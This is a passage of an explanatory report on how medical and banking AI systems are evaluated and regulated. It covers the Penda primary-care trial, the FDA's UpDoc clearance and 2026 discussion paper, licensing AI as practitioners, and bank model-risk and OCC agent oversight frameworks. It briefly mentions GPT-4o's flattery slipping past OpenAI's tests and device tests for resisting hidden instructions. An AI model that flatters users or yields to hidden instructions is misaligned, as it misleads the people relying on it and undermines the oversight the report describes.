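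The drawback is that one number reflects the combined effect of the model, prompt, interface, staff and patients. A disappointing result could mean that the advice was bad, that it arrived too late or that clinicians ignored it, and researchers need other measurements to tell which. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review the 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so bad advice was probably not the main reason for the small effect.

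Researchers also have to choose an outcome. Deaths from sepsis are an obvious choice for a sepsis alert, but AI Consult covers everything from rashes to chest pain. Hospital admissions and deaths would matter for all of these patients, but only 31 occurred among the patients analysed, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still unclear which outcome is best for testing a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care.

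### One version in one network

The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). By then vendors had begun to retire GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

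The model version tested is slightly unclear. The paper describes it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April, so either clinicians used an earlier version for the first patients or the description is imprecise.

The tool's effect also depends on the setting. Penda is a private, urban network that already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. An earlier system of automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A rural public clinic might gain more because it has more mistakes to prevent, or less because it lacks the computers and staff to support the tool.

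*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a modest remedy: researchers should state exactly how far their findings reach. It treats a single study as evidence about one configuration and provides a template for the claim. For the Penda trial, the completed template would read roughly as follows:

At 16 Penda clinics in mid-2025, some clinicians were assigned to AI Consult with GPT-4o, while others used the same record system without it. The estimated effect of assigning clinicians to AI Consult was 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients within 14 days, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Applying this result to other clinics, models or prompts requires more evidence.

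The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The earlier study's results for history-taking, diagnosis and treatment would meet that threshold, but its result for tests (p = 0.034) would not. Following these rules would make reporting more honest, but a clinic still wouldn't know what to expect from next year's model, and the guidelines acknowledge that AI systems change faster than experiments can keep up.

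### Letting the system change during the trial

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose letting the system change during a trial instead of freezing it. In this approach, which they call dynamic deployment, the treatment under test includes the users, the interface, the workflow and the process for updating the model. Developers may retrain the model, rewrite prompts, train staff or switch vendors while the hospital continuously measures outcomes.

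This conflicts with the 2026 guidelines, which list model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommend fixing the version. The disagreement is partly about what the trial should estimate. A trial of a fixed version estimates the effect of that version, while a trial of dynamic deployment estimates the average effect of running and updating the system over the whole period. The second estimate may be more useful to a hospital signing a three-year contract.

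But an average can hide a bad update. Suppose one version prevents 10 failures per 1,000 patients and treats 4,000 people, and its replacement causes 5 extra failures per 1,000 and treats 1,000. The average is

$$\frac{4000 \times 10 - 1000 \times 5}{5000} = 7$$

failures prevented per 1,000 patients. The trial would report a benefit even though the version now in use does harm.

Rosenthal and colleagues point out that adaptive trials have existed for more than 30 years. Early-phase drug trials, for instance, use results from previous patients to choose the next patient's dose. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because ten milligrams of a drug is the same treatment throughout a trial, while a new language model is a different treatment, and results for the old model may be of little use in predicting how the new one will perform.

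Platform trials are a closer match. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes them as trials centred on a disease, in which researchers evaluate new treatments as they become available. A trial of AI Consult could handle a model update in a similar way:

1. Before the trial, the researchers decide which changes are minor repairs and which create a new version.
2. When a new model arrives, they run it in silent mode on current visits and have experts review its alerts.
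3. If the alerts are good enough, they randomly assign some clinicians to the new version. Others keep the old version or work without the assistant.
4. They compare each version only with unassisted clinicians working in the same weeks, because the mix of illnesses changes with the seasons.
5. They check the results at planned intervals and withdraw any version that crosses a limit set in advance.

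Repeated checks need stricter statistical thresholds, because five checks at the usual 5% level have about a 14% chance of showing a difference when there is none. Clinicians who switch versions will also bring habits they learned from the old one. If the vendor retires the old model halfway through, the researchers can still use the results they have, but they can't collect more.

The biggest obstacle is the number of patients. At the Penda trial's rate of enrolment, recruiting 32,000 patients would take more than nine months, and each new version of the system would need another group that size. Researchers could reduce this number by assuming that the new version resembles the old one and giving the earlier results partial weight. That assumption is reasonable for a small change to the prompt but risky for a new model.

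They could also measure something more common than treatment failure, such as errors in the notes. But Penda's notes improved without a clear improvement in patients' health, so better notes wouldn't be enough to show that a new version helps patients.

When a full trial is impractical, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent mode followed by a limited rollout. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates a tool that finds suitable trials for patients, recommends new local testing after any substantial change to the model, prompts or retrieval.

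### Is AI Consult an agent?

AI Consult isn't an agent, because the model doesn't call tools or act on their results. The record software determines when to call the model, the model returns one response, and the clinician decides whether to act on it. The model receives the revised record at the next check, which creates a kind of loop, but the clinician carries out every action in it.

The Penda studies are therefore evidence that hospitals can run trials of a language model in use, but not that agents are safe or useful there. Trials of any language model are still rare in medicine. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

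The numbers are even smaller for agents. Yi and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies of clinical agents, none of which was a prospective multicentre trial. Another review found seven studies across all of healthcare, only one of which used its system with real patients. A third, on brain imaging, found one randomised trial. It also found that about 30% of the papers it screened used the word "agentic" for conventional deep learning, so even these counts depend on how "agent" is defined.

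A randomised trial could in principle test an agent, because it compares patients' outcomes however many steps the agent took. But if the agent orders tests or changes prescriptions itself, the risk to patients is greater than at Penda, where a clinician could reject bad advice before it reached the patient. In *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Ahn (2026) calls for silent trials, studies in ordinary workflows and then interventional studies before agents influence care. Rosenthal and colleagues also warn that the risks of letting a fully autonomous system keep learning during use may outweigh the benefits.

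## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper and the UpDoc clearance: narrowing the task or examining competence

A trial like Penda's takes thousands of patients, and its results apply to one version of the software. Regulators need a quicker way to decide which devices companies may sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally asks what a device is for and reviews the evidence for that use. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an insulin app with a conversational agent, as a dose calculator. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on judging generative AI devices differently, by testing their competence somewhat as medical boards test doctors.

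### How the FDA clears a device for one use

A company that wants to sell a medical device must state its intended use, including who the patients are and what the device does for them. Most AI devices then reach the market through a 510(k) notification, the route for moderate-risk devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA must find the new device "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.

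Stating a device's use in advance defines much of what an external validation needs, such as the target population, inputs and output. But a 510(k) is not an external validation, and a device can get 510(k) clearance without any data on patients' outcomes.

A company normally needs a new notification for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it agree some changes with the FDA in advance:

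1. The company lists the changes it expects to make, and the tests and pass marks for each.
2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
3. When the company makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the device passes, the company can release the update without asking the FDA again.
4. If a change falls outside the plan, the company goes back to the ordinary rule.

The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They suit changes whose effects a company can specify beforehand, so new language model weights would be hard to cover.

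### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc is for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor or other provider chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, missed doses and symptoms by typing or by talking to the "UpDoc Agent". The software calculates the next dose from the provider's rules.

The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients use through a keypad. The clearance letter and company summary (FDA, 2025) list UpDoc's main additions as voice and chat, symptom reports, and a lock. The lock stops dosing and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom the plan doesn't cover.

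The summary states that "No clinical testing was performed." FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also marks non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity documentation and usability studies, in which patients and providers carried out the critical tasks. Neither document mentions a language model or reports how often the agent correctly records what a patient says. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes a trial, published in 2023, in which the technology improved blood sugar control and helped patients reach the right dose sooner, but the FDA's decision did not rest on that trial.

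To see what the clearance covers, let $\hat{x}$ be the values the software has on record for a patient and $p$ the provider's plan. The next dose is

$$d = g(\hat{x}, p)$$

The function $g$ always returns the same dose for the same values and plan, so engineers can check it against the plan as they would any calculator. But when a patient reports by voice or chat, the agent supplies $\hat{x}$.

Suppose a plan adds 2 units of insulin if the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL (the example is invented). The patient's readings are 112, 118 and 124, which average 118, so the dose should stay the same. If the agent hears "one eighteen" as "one eighty", the average becomes 139 and the dose goes up. UpDoc's default limit of 20% on any change would not prevent this for someone taking 20 units, because it allows an increase of up to 4 units. The limit makes a single mistake less dangerous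 but doesn't detect it. A patient can avoid this mistake by linking a glucose meter, which sends its readings directly to the app.

Symptoms are harder to record than numbers. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" in the mornings may have low blood sugar. UpDoc doesn't diagnose symptoms, but it has to recognise the remark as a symptom before the lock can work.

UpDoc's design therefore turns the dosing decision, but not the whole conversation, back into a fixed task. An evaluator can still label the agent's entries right or wrong by comparing them with what the patient said. The natural test would be to count the wrong entries the agent makes from recordings of real patients, with their accents and vague remarks. The change control plan requires data from new sources to match manually entered values exactly. But even an error rate of 1%, which an error-free test of 300 spoken readings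 could not rule out, would mean three to four wrong entries a year for a patient who reports one reading a day.

The plan allows UpDoc to add languages, data sources and newly approved insulins. Every change must pass all regression tests and leave the core dosing decisions unchanged. The plan also allows UpDoc to add insulin sliding scales and carbohydrate counting, which are hard to call minor changes because both affect how the software calculates a dose. It does not list replacing the language model behind the agent, so UpDoc would have to decide whether that change could significantly affect safety and therefore require a new notification.

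Accounts differ on whether the FDA has cleared any generative AI device. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared software to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) accepts that description. But after the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The two claims may be compatible if the FDA regards UpDoc as a calculator with a conversational way of entering data. Either way, the clearance is weak evidence of how the FDA would judge an agent that chose the dose itself.

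### Two axes of risk

The FDA published the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stresses on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change in policy, and it doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington notes that the FDA's previous discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

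Generative devices are hard to test because their inputs are open-ended and their models change. The FDA's paper starts from this problem, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Nobody can test every input, so the FDA suggests basing the amount of evidence a device needs on the device's risk.

One axis of risk is how independently the device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A score for future heart disease, like QRISK's, belongs in the first position. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples:

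| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge advice by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and drift into instructions.

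Needless referrals would count as harm, as would missed emergencies, because a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect safety score by sending everyone to hospital.

The FDA also gives advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as an example of serious consequences. UpDoc gives such advice, yet the FDA cleared it without clinical testing. A doctor had set the rules, so UpDoc's advice was much easier to check than the same advice from a language model using its own judgement. The four positions don't clearly distinguish the two cases, and they probably should.

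In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that if requirements rise sharply at a boundary, companies will design around it instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, so a company could place its device on the grid and still not know which study to run.

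### Testing competence

The FDA argues for a competency-based approach on the grounds that nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet. The approach would start with benchmark tests of the device that don't involve treating patients. Companies would test the finished product as configured for use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This is the right thing to test, since a prompt can change how a model behaves.

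Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests might cover, in four groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty | Does the device resist hidden instructions and emotional pressure? |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it ask follow-up questions? Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function? |
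| Generalisability | Consistency, performance across groups | Does it give the same advice when the question is reworded, or asked in a dialect? |
| Agents | Planning and use of tools | Does it notice a tool's error and stop for approval before an irreversible action? |

These elements cover several of the failures in earlier tests of chatbots and agents. The Oxford chatbots, for example, often didn't ask for details users had left out. But if the FDA combined ten scores into one pass mark, it would have to choose weights, and the weights could decide which device passed, as they can on HealthBench.

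The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on records of real patients
- shadow deployment, another name for silent mode
- conversations with trained actors playing patients
- having clinicians judge the device's work on real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

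Testing with actors is an important step for a device that holds conversations because actors can answer its questions. However, an actor who has studied a script may describe the symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

The FDA says the people who grade the device should be independent of both its manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, and that the same would apply if the grader were a language model. Innolitics reads this as accepting model graders, but the sentence it quotes means only that the independence rule would cover them. The rule is sensible because models are biased towards their own answers.

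Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards differ because a panel can correct its members' individual mistakes, while half of all clinicians are worse than the median. Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how the median-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm.

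The FDA also asks how large such studies should be. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in 10% of cases, and the FDA wants to rule out a device that is more than 2 percentage points worse. For an 80% chance of showing this when the device is in fact equally good, a study would need roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} \approx 3500$$

cases in each group. Clinicians would have to judge about 7,000 cases, which helps to explain why companies want to use model graders.

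### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The Chamber of Commerce objects to testing "competency" at all. It wants the FDA to test defined tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatment options and recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Those tasks are close to the FDA's elements, so the two sides might run many of the same tests but would interpret the results differently. The Chamber would report how well the device did each task, while a general claim of competence would also need evidence of construct validity. The Chamber's position is safer because a company could support its claims directly with the test results.

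Lenz (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. But they normally base their pass marks on a specification of what the device must do, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write one for an open-ended device. She suggests addressing this question before discussing test methods. UpDoc's manufacturer could write a specification because a provider's plan determines the correct dose.

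Congress may also act. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Rolling evaluation could help with products that change too often for a fixed list of agreed updates to cover. The draft was open for comment until 1 December 2026.

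### Models from other companies, and agents

Many device makers will build on another company's language model. They may know little about how it was trained, and the developer can change it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "foundation model device master file". The developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model, such as its architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and any commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission.

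Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares this to drug regulation, where a supplier of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The comparison with capsules works less well for behaviour than for fixed ingredients. A drug maker may learn most of what it needs to know about a capsule from its composition, but a model's architecture reveals little about the advice it will give. The commitment to announce updates would probably be the most useful part of a file. Even with that commitment, Anthropic could not have warned anyone at first about the server faults that affected Claude in 2025, because it didn't know about them. The FDA acknowledges that developers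 have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make them take part. It also asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes in someone else's model.

In the paper, the FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. It notes that some agents may not be medical devices, and asks whether those that are need extra evaluation and oversight. Having agents pause for approval before an irreversible action would help, provided the person approving it has the time and knowledge to spot a mistake.

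### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Bressman and colleagues (2025) take the comparison with doctors further and propose licensing AI systems. Like clinicians, the systems would have to pass an examination, practise under supervision and face discipline. The FDA's paper cites a similar framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, but the FDA would adapt the idea to device law.

A licence is attractive because it doesn't require a list of every task. A licensed doctor can treat a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses that no examiner thought of. The regulator relies on the examination to predict how the doctor will practise.

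That makes the examination a kind of predictive model, with the score as its input. Let $X$ be the score and $Y$ the quality of care the candidate later gives. Suppose researchers have studied the relationship between the two among doctors. Using the same pass mark for language models assumes that

$$E[Y \mid X = x, \text{doctor}] = E[Y \mid X = x, \text{model}]$$

Evaluators make the same kind of assumption when they apply results from one hospital's patients to another's. There are good reasons to doubt it here. A written examination can leave out many abilities that nearly every medical graduate has, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question. A language model may have the knowledge the examination tests without having those abilities.

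The Oxford trial suggests how large the gap can be, since the models alone identified conditions far better than the people who used them. But the trial had no group advised by doctors, so it can't show how much of that gap is specific to models.

Examiners could respond by testing models in conversations with actors, as the FDA suggests, which would make the examination a better predictor. They would also have to keep the questions secret so that models could not memorise the answers during training.

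Licensing also relies on the practitioner being the one who passed the examination. But GPT-4's answers to some medical licensing questions changed between March and June 2023, so a board that had licensed the March version would have had to examine the June version separately. This would be quicker than re-examining a doctor, because a model can answer thousands of questions in a day. Examiners can also repeat each question to see whether the answer changes.

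Another difference is that one model may replace thousands of doctors. If 5% of doctors would fail to recognise a rare illness, and 1,000 patients with that illness each see a different doctor, about 50 will get the wrong diagnosis. If they all consult the same model, and it has a 5% chance of being unable to recognise the illness, the expected number of wrong diagnoses is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. A model therefore needs a much longer and broader examination than any one doctor. But once someone finds the mistake, the developer may be able to correct it in every copy.

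Supervision would carry over better than the examination, since it tests the model on real patients and clinicians can correct its mistakes. But the evidence applies only to the version under supervision, so an important update would restart the supervision period. Discipline would work differently, because doctors have a personal reason to avoid losing their licence, while for software the pressure would fall on the company. Suspending a widely used model would also take it away from all its users at once, so a regulator might hesitate unless an older version or another service could replace it.

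An examination is still useful for rejecting bad systems. A model that misses obvious emergencies in written cases is unlikely to do better with patients who describe their symptoms poorly. A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail, and a system that passes should still go through supervised use.

### Less evidence before release, more after

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a notable theme of the discussion paper. To monitor a device, a company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

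Innolitics, which advises companies on FDA submissions, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the model on one group of patients, may bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal failures nobody anticipated. Monitoring continues after the model or the patients change, and a company can start paying for it once the product is earning money. Most of this is right, but the company gets an earlier product and lower initial costs, while the risk falls on patients who use the product before monitoring finds a fault.

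How many patients that would be depends on how much the reviewers read. Suppose they check a random fraction $q$ of conversations immediately and recognise every fault they see. The average number of faulty conversations up to and including the first one they find is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,q\,(1-q)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{q}$$

If reviewers read 2% of conversations, it takes an average of 50 faulty conversations for one to be reviewed. This number is the same for common and rare faults, but a rare fault takes longer to find. There is a 13% chance that the first 100 faulty conversations all go unreviewed ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). If the reviewers recognise only half of the faults they read, the average rises to 100.

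Earlier access to a useful product may justify fifty bad suggestions about poison ivy, but it would not justify fifty wrong decisions about clot-dissolving drugs. Accepting some errors for earlier access therefore makes sense for devices towards the low-risk corner of the FDA's grid. Even there, a company could make early release safer by having clinicians review every conversation with the first few thousand users, which would give them a chance to catch a fault the first time it appeared. The company could then reduce the share they review as evidence accumulates, and increase it again after each update. It would also need to be able to restore the previous version.

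Repeating the benchmarks is cheaper than clinical review and could reveal an unannounced change by a vendor. But it would miss anything the original benchmarks missed, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. People who review conversations can notice new kinds of failure, but unless patients are followed up, they may not find out that someone the device reassured later went to hospital.

It is uncertain whether companies would monitor their products properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Healthcare Dive reported that the industry group AdvaMed, responding to an earlier FDA request for comments, opposed universal monitoring requirements and asked for an approach based on risk and existing quality rules.

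Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring it describes. The FDA should settle that before it lowers the evidence required for release, because a company whose product is already on the market has less reason to agree to strict monitoring.

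## US bank supervision: from model validation to controls on use

Examiners from the US bank supervisors judge how well a bank manages its models, including how it validates them. The supervisors don't approve each model a bank uses, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device before a company can sell it. In April 2026 the supervisors revised their guidance on validation but left out generative and agentic AI. In November one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems. Most of it concerns what a bank lets an AI system do and how the bank would stop it.

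### How a bank validates a credit score

A credit score is a fixed-task predictive model. It takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and estimates the chance that the applicant will default. Validating it has three main parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Someone who didn't build the model checks whether its data, predictors and assumptions make sense. They might ask whether a score built during a boom can be expected to work in a recession.
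- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's estimates with what happened.
- **Monitoring.** The bank repeats its checks while the model is in use and watches for changes in the applicants or the data.

Here is an invented outcomes analysis of 10,000 loans after 12 months:

| Risk group | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 66 |
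| Medium | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 150 |
| High | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 168 |

The score ranks the groups correctly but is poorly calibrated, with 384 defaults where it predicted 300. Chance could explain the six extra defaults in the low-risk group, but is very unlikely to explain the 48 in the high-risk group unless an event such as a recession made many borrowers default together. The bank could recalibrate the score, charge risky borrowers more or lend to fewer of them.

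Monitoring scores as people apply can warn the bank of a change in risk long before anyone defaults. Suppose the share of high-risk applicants rises from 10% to 25%, while the low-risk share falls from 60% to 40%. Even if the score's original estimates were right, the expected default rate would rise from 3.0% to 4.8%.

The labels are incomplete even here, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

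### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance they had used since the 2010s. The Federal Reserve issued the new text with letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

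The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This definition includes credit scores but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC says it won't criticise a bank for not complying. Excluding AI agents therefore left banks without the agencies' usual advice on how to test agents, but didn't lift a strict rule.

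The agencies based this exclusion on the type of technology, so it covers some systems that a bank could validate in the ordinary way. For example, if a language model gives a quantitative estimate of an applicant's chance of default, the bank can compare that estimate with repayments. Researchers tested GPT-5.3's estimates of the risk of death in intensive care in much the same way. Excluding only systems whose outputs can't be compared with a later outcome would have made more sense.

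### What outcomes analysis loses with an agent

*SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, argues that the guidance suits models that produce a number for a person to read and act on. An agent that pays invoices may act without producing a number. An assistant that drafts memos produces text, but nothing that happens later makes a memo right or wrong.

| What outcomes analysis needs | Credit score | Payment agent | Drafting assistant |
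|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate made in advance | Each applicant's chance of default | Usually none, only a decision to pay or not | None |
| A recorded outcome | Default within 12 months | Some mistakes, through complaints or missing money | None, unless someone grades the draft |
| The same model throughout | The equation stays the same until the bank changes it | The vendor may change the weights, and the bank may change the prompt | The same difficulty |

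Without estimates from the payment agent, the bank can't calculate an AUC or check calibration. It can still count wrong payments, but it has to find them first. Suppliers will complain if they aren't paid but may not report being paid twice, so the bank would get a more accurate error rate by checking a random sample of payments against the invoices.

Waiting for outcomes is a problem when models change quickly. OpenAI plans to retire its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 after 16 months. If a bank had used that snapshot to assess loans from the first day, it would have one-year default results for only the first four months of loans by the time the model is retired.

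Tetrate, a software company, blames random variation in the output. It argues that this "breaks" outcomes analysis, independent validation and monitoring, and makes confidence intervals uselessly wide. That overstates the problem. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, each run once. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. The margin is the same whether the agent always fails the same tenth of tasks or has a one in ten chance of failing each task. Another validator wouldn't get identical answers but should get a similar success rate. Random variation matters more when the bank compares single answers, which is why regression tests repeat each case.

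The review of conceptual soundness carries over in part. A validator can ask why the bank chose an agent over fixed rules, and whether the agent has the information and tools it needs. But nobody can inspect a language model's weights to see how much each input contributes, as a validator can with a simple credit score. Tetrate considers the analysis challenging for language models but finds it reassuring that it only has to be done once. The bank would have to repeat it, however, if the vendor replaced the weights.

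### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. On 4 November 2026 it published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for its examiners. Since an executive order in September, the federal government has called AI "super intelligence", so the term covers ordinary chatbots as well as anything more advanced.

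The framework creates no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that examiners can still refer to the framework when they inspect a bank.

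The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two of the components, human controls and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each:

| Pillar | What it covers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if it is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval or monitoring, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
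| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability, human approval or monitoring, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Containing a failure and recovering from it | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

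The purpose component does the most to make validation possible. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests describing a system's limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". Instead of writing that an agent "handles finance", a bank could write that it may pay an invoice of up to $10,000 from an approved supplier if the invoice matches a purchase order. An evaluator could then sample such invoices and count the correct payments.

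The OCC also says a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Tau-bench can miss such failures. To find them, a bank would need a log of the agent's actions.

The OCC suggests adapting existing validation principles, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Steptoe reports the OCC's view that testing a system at one point in time may not be enough if the outputs vary, or if model updates, prompts or third parties change the system's behaviour. How often a bank tests, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how fast the system changes and how much harm it could do. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

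Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists types of tests the OCC mentions, including attacks by specialist testers and grading by a language model. These tests are sensible, but a bank still has to choose its own cases and pass marks. It also has to learn of a change before it can retest. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* says the OCC encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes. A vendor may depend on another company's model, and Greenberg Traurig warns that the bank may have no contract with that company, but the bank remains responsible whether or not it has one.

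### A drafting assistant and a payment agent

Examiners may sort a system's uses into four tiers to decide how closely to examine it. Steptoe lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its outputs, and where the system came from. The OCC sets no fixed formula for combining these factors and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

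Suppose a bank buys a language model from a vendor and uses it both as an assistant that helps staff write internal memos and as an agent that checks suppliers' invoices and releases payments.

| Factor | Drafting assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | A colleague reads a wrong sentence | Money goes to the wrong account |
| Reversibility | Staff delete the sentence | The bank may not recover the money |
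| Customer or financial impact | None directly | Direct |
| Autonomy | An employee decides what to keep | The agent pays without approval |
| Data | Internal policies | Account numbers and payment histories |
| Explainability | An employee can check the draft against the policies | The bank has to reconstruct why the agent paid |
| Origin | Outside vendor | The same vendor |
| Likely tier | 4, the lowest | 1, critical |

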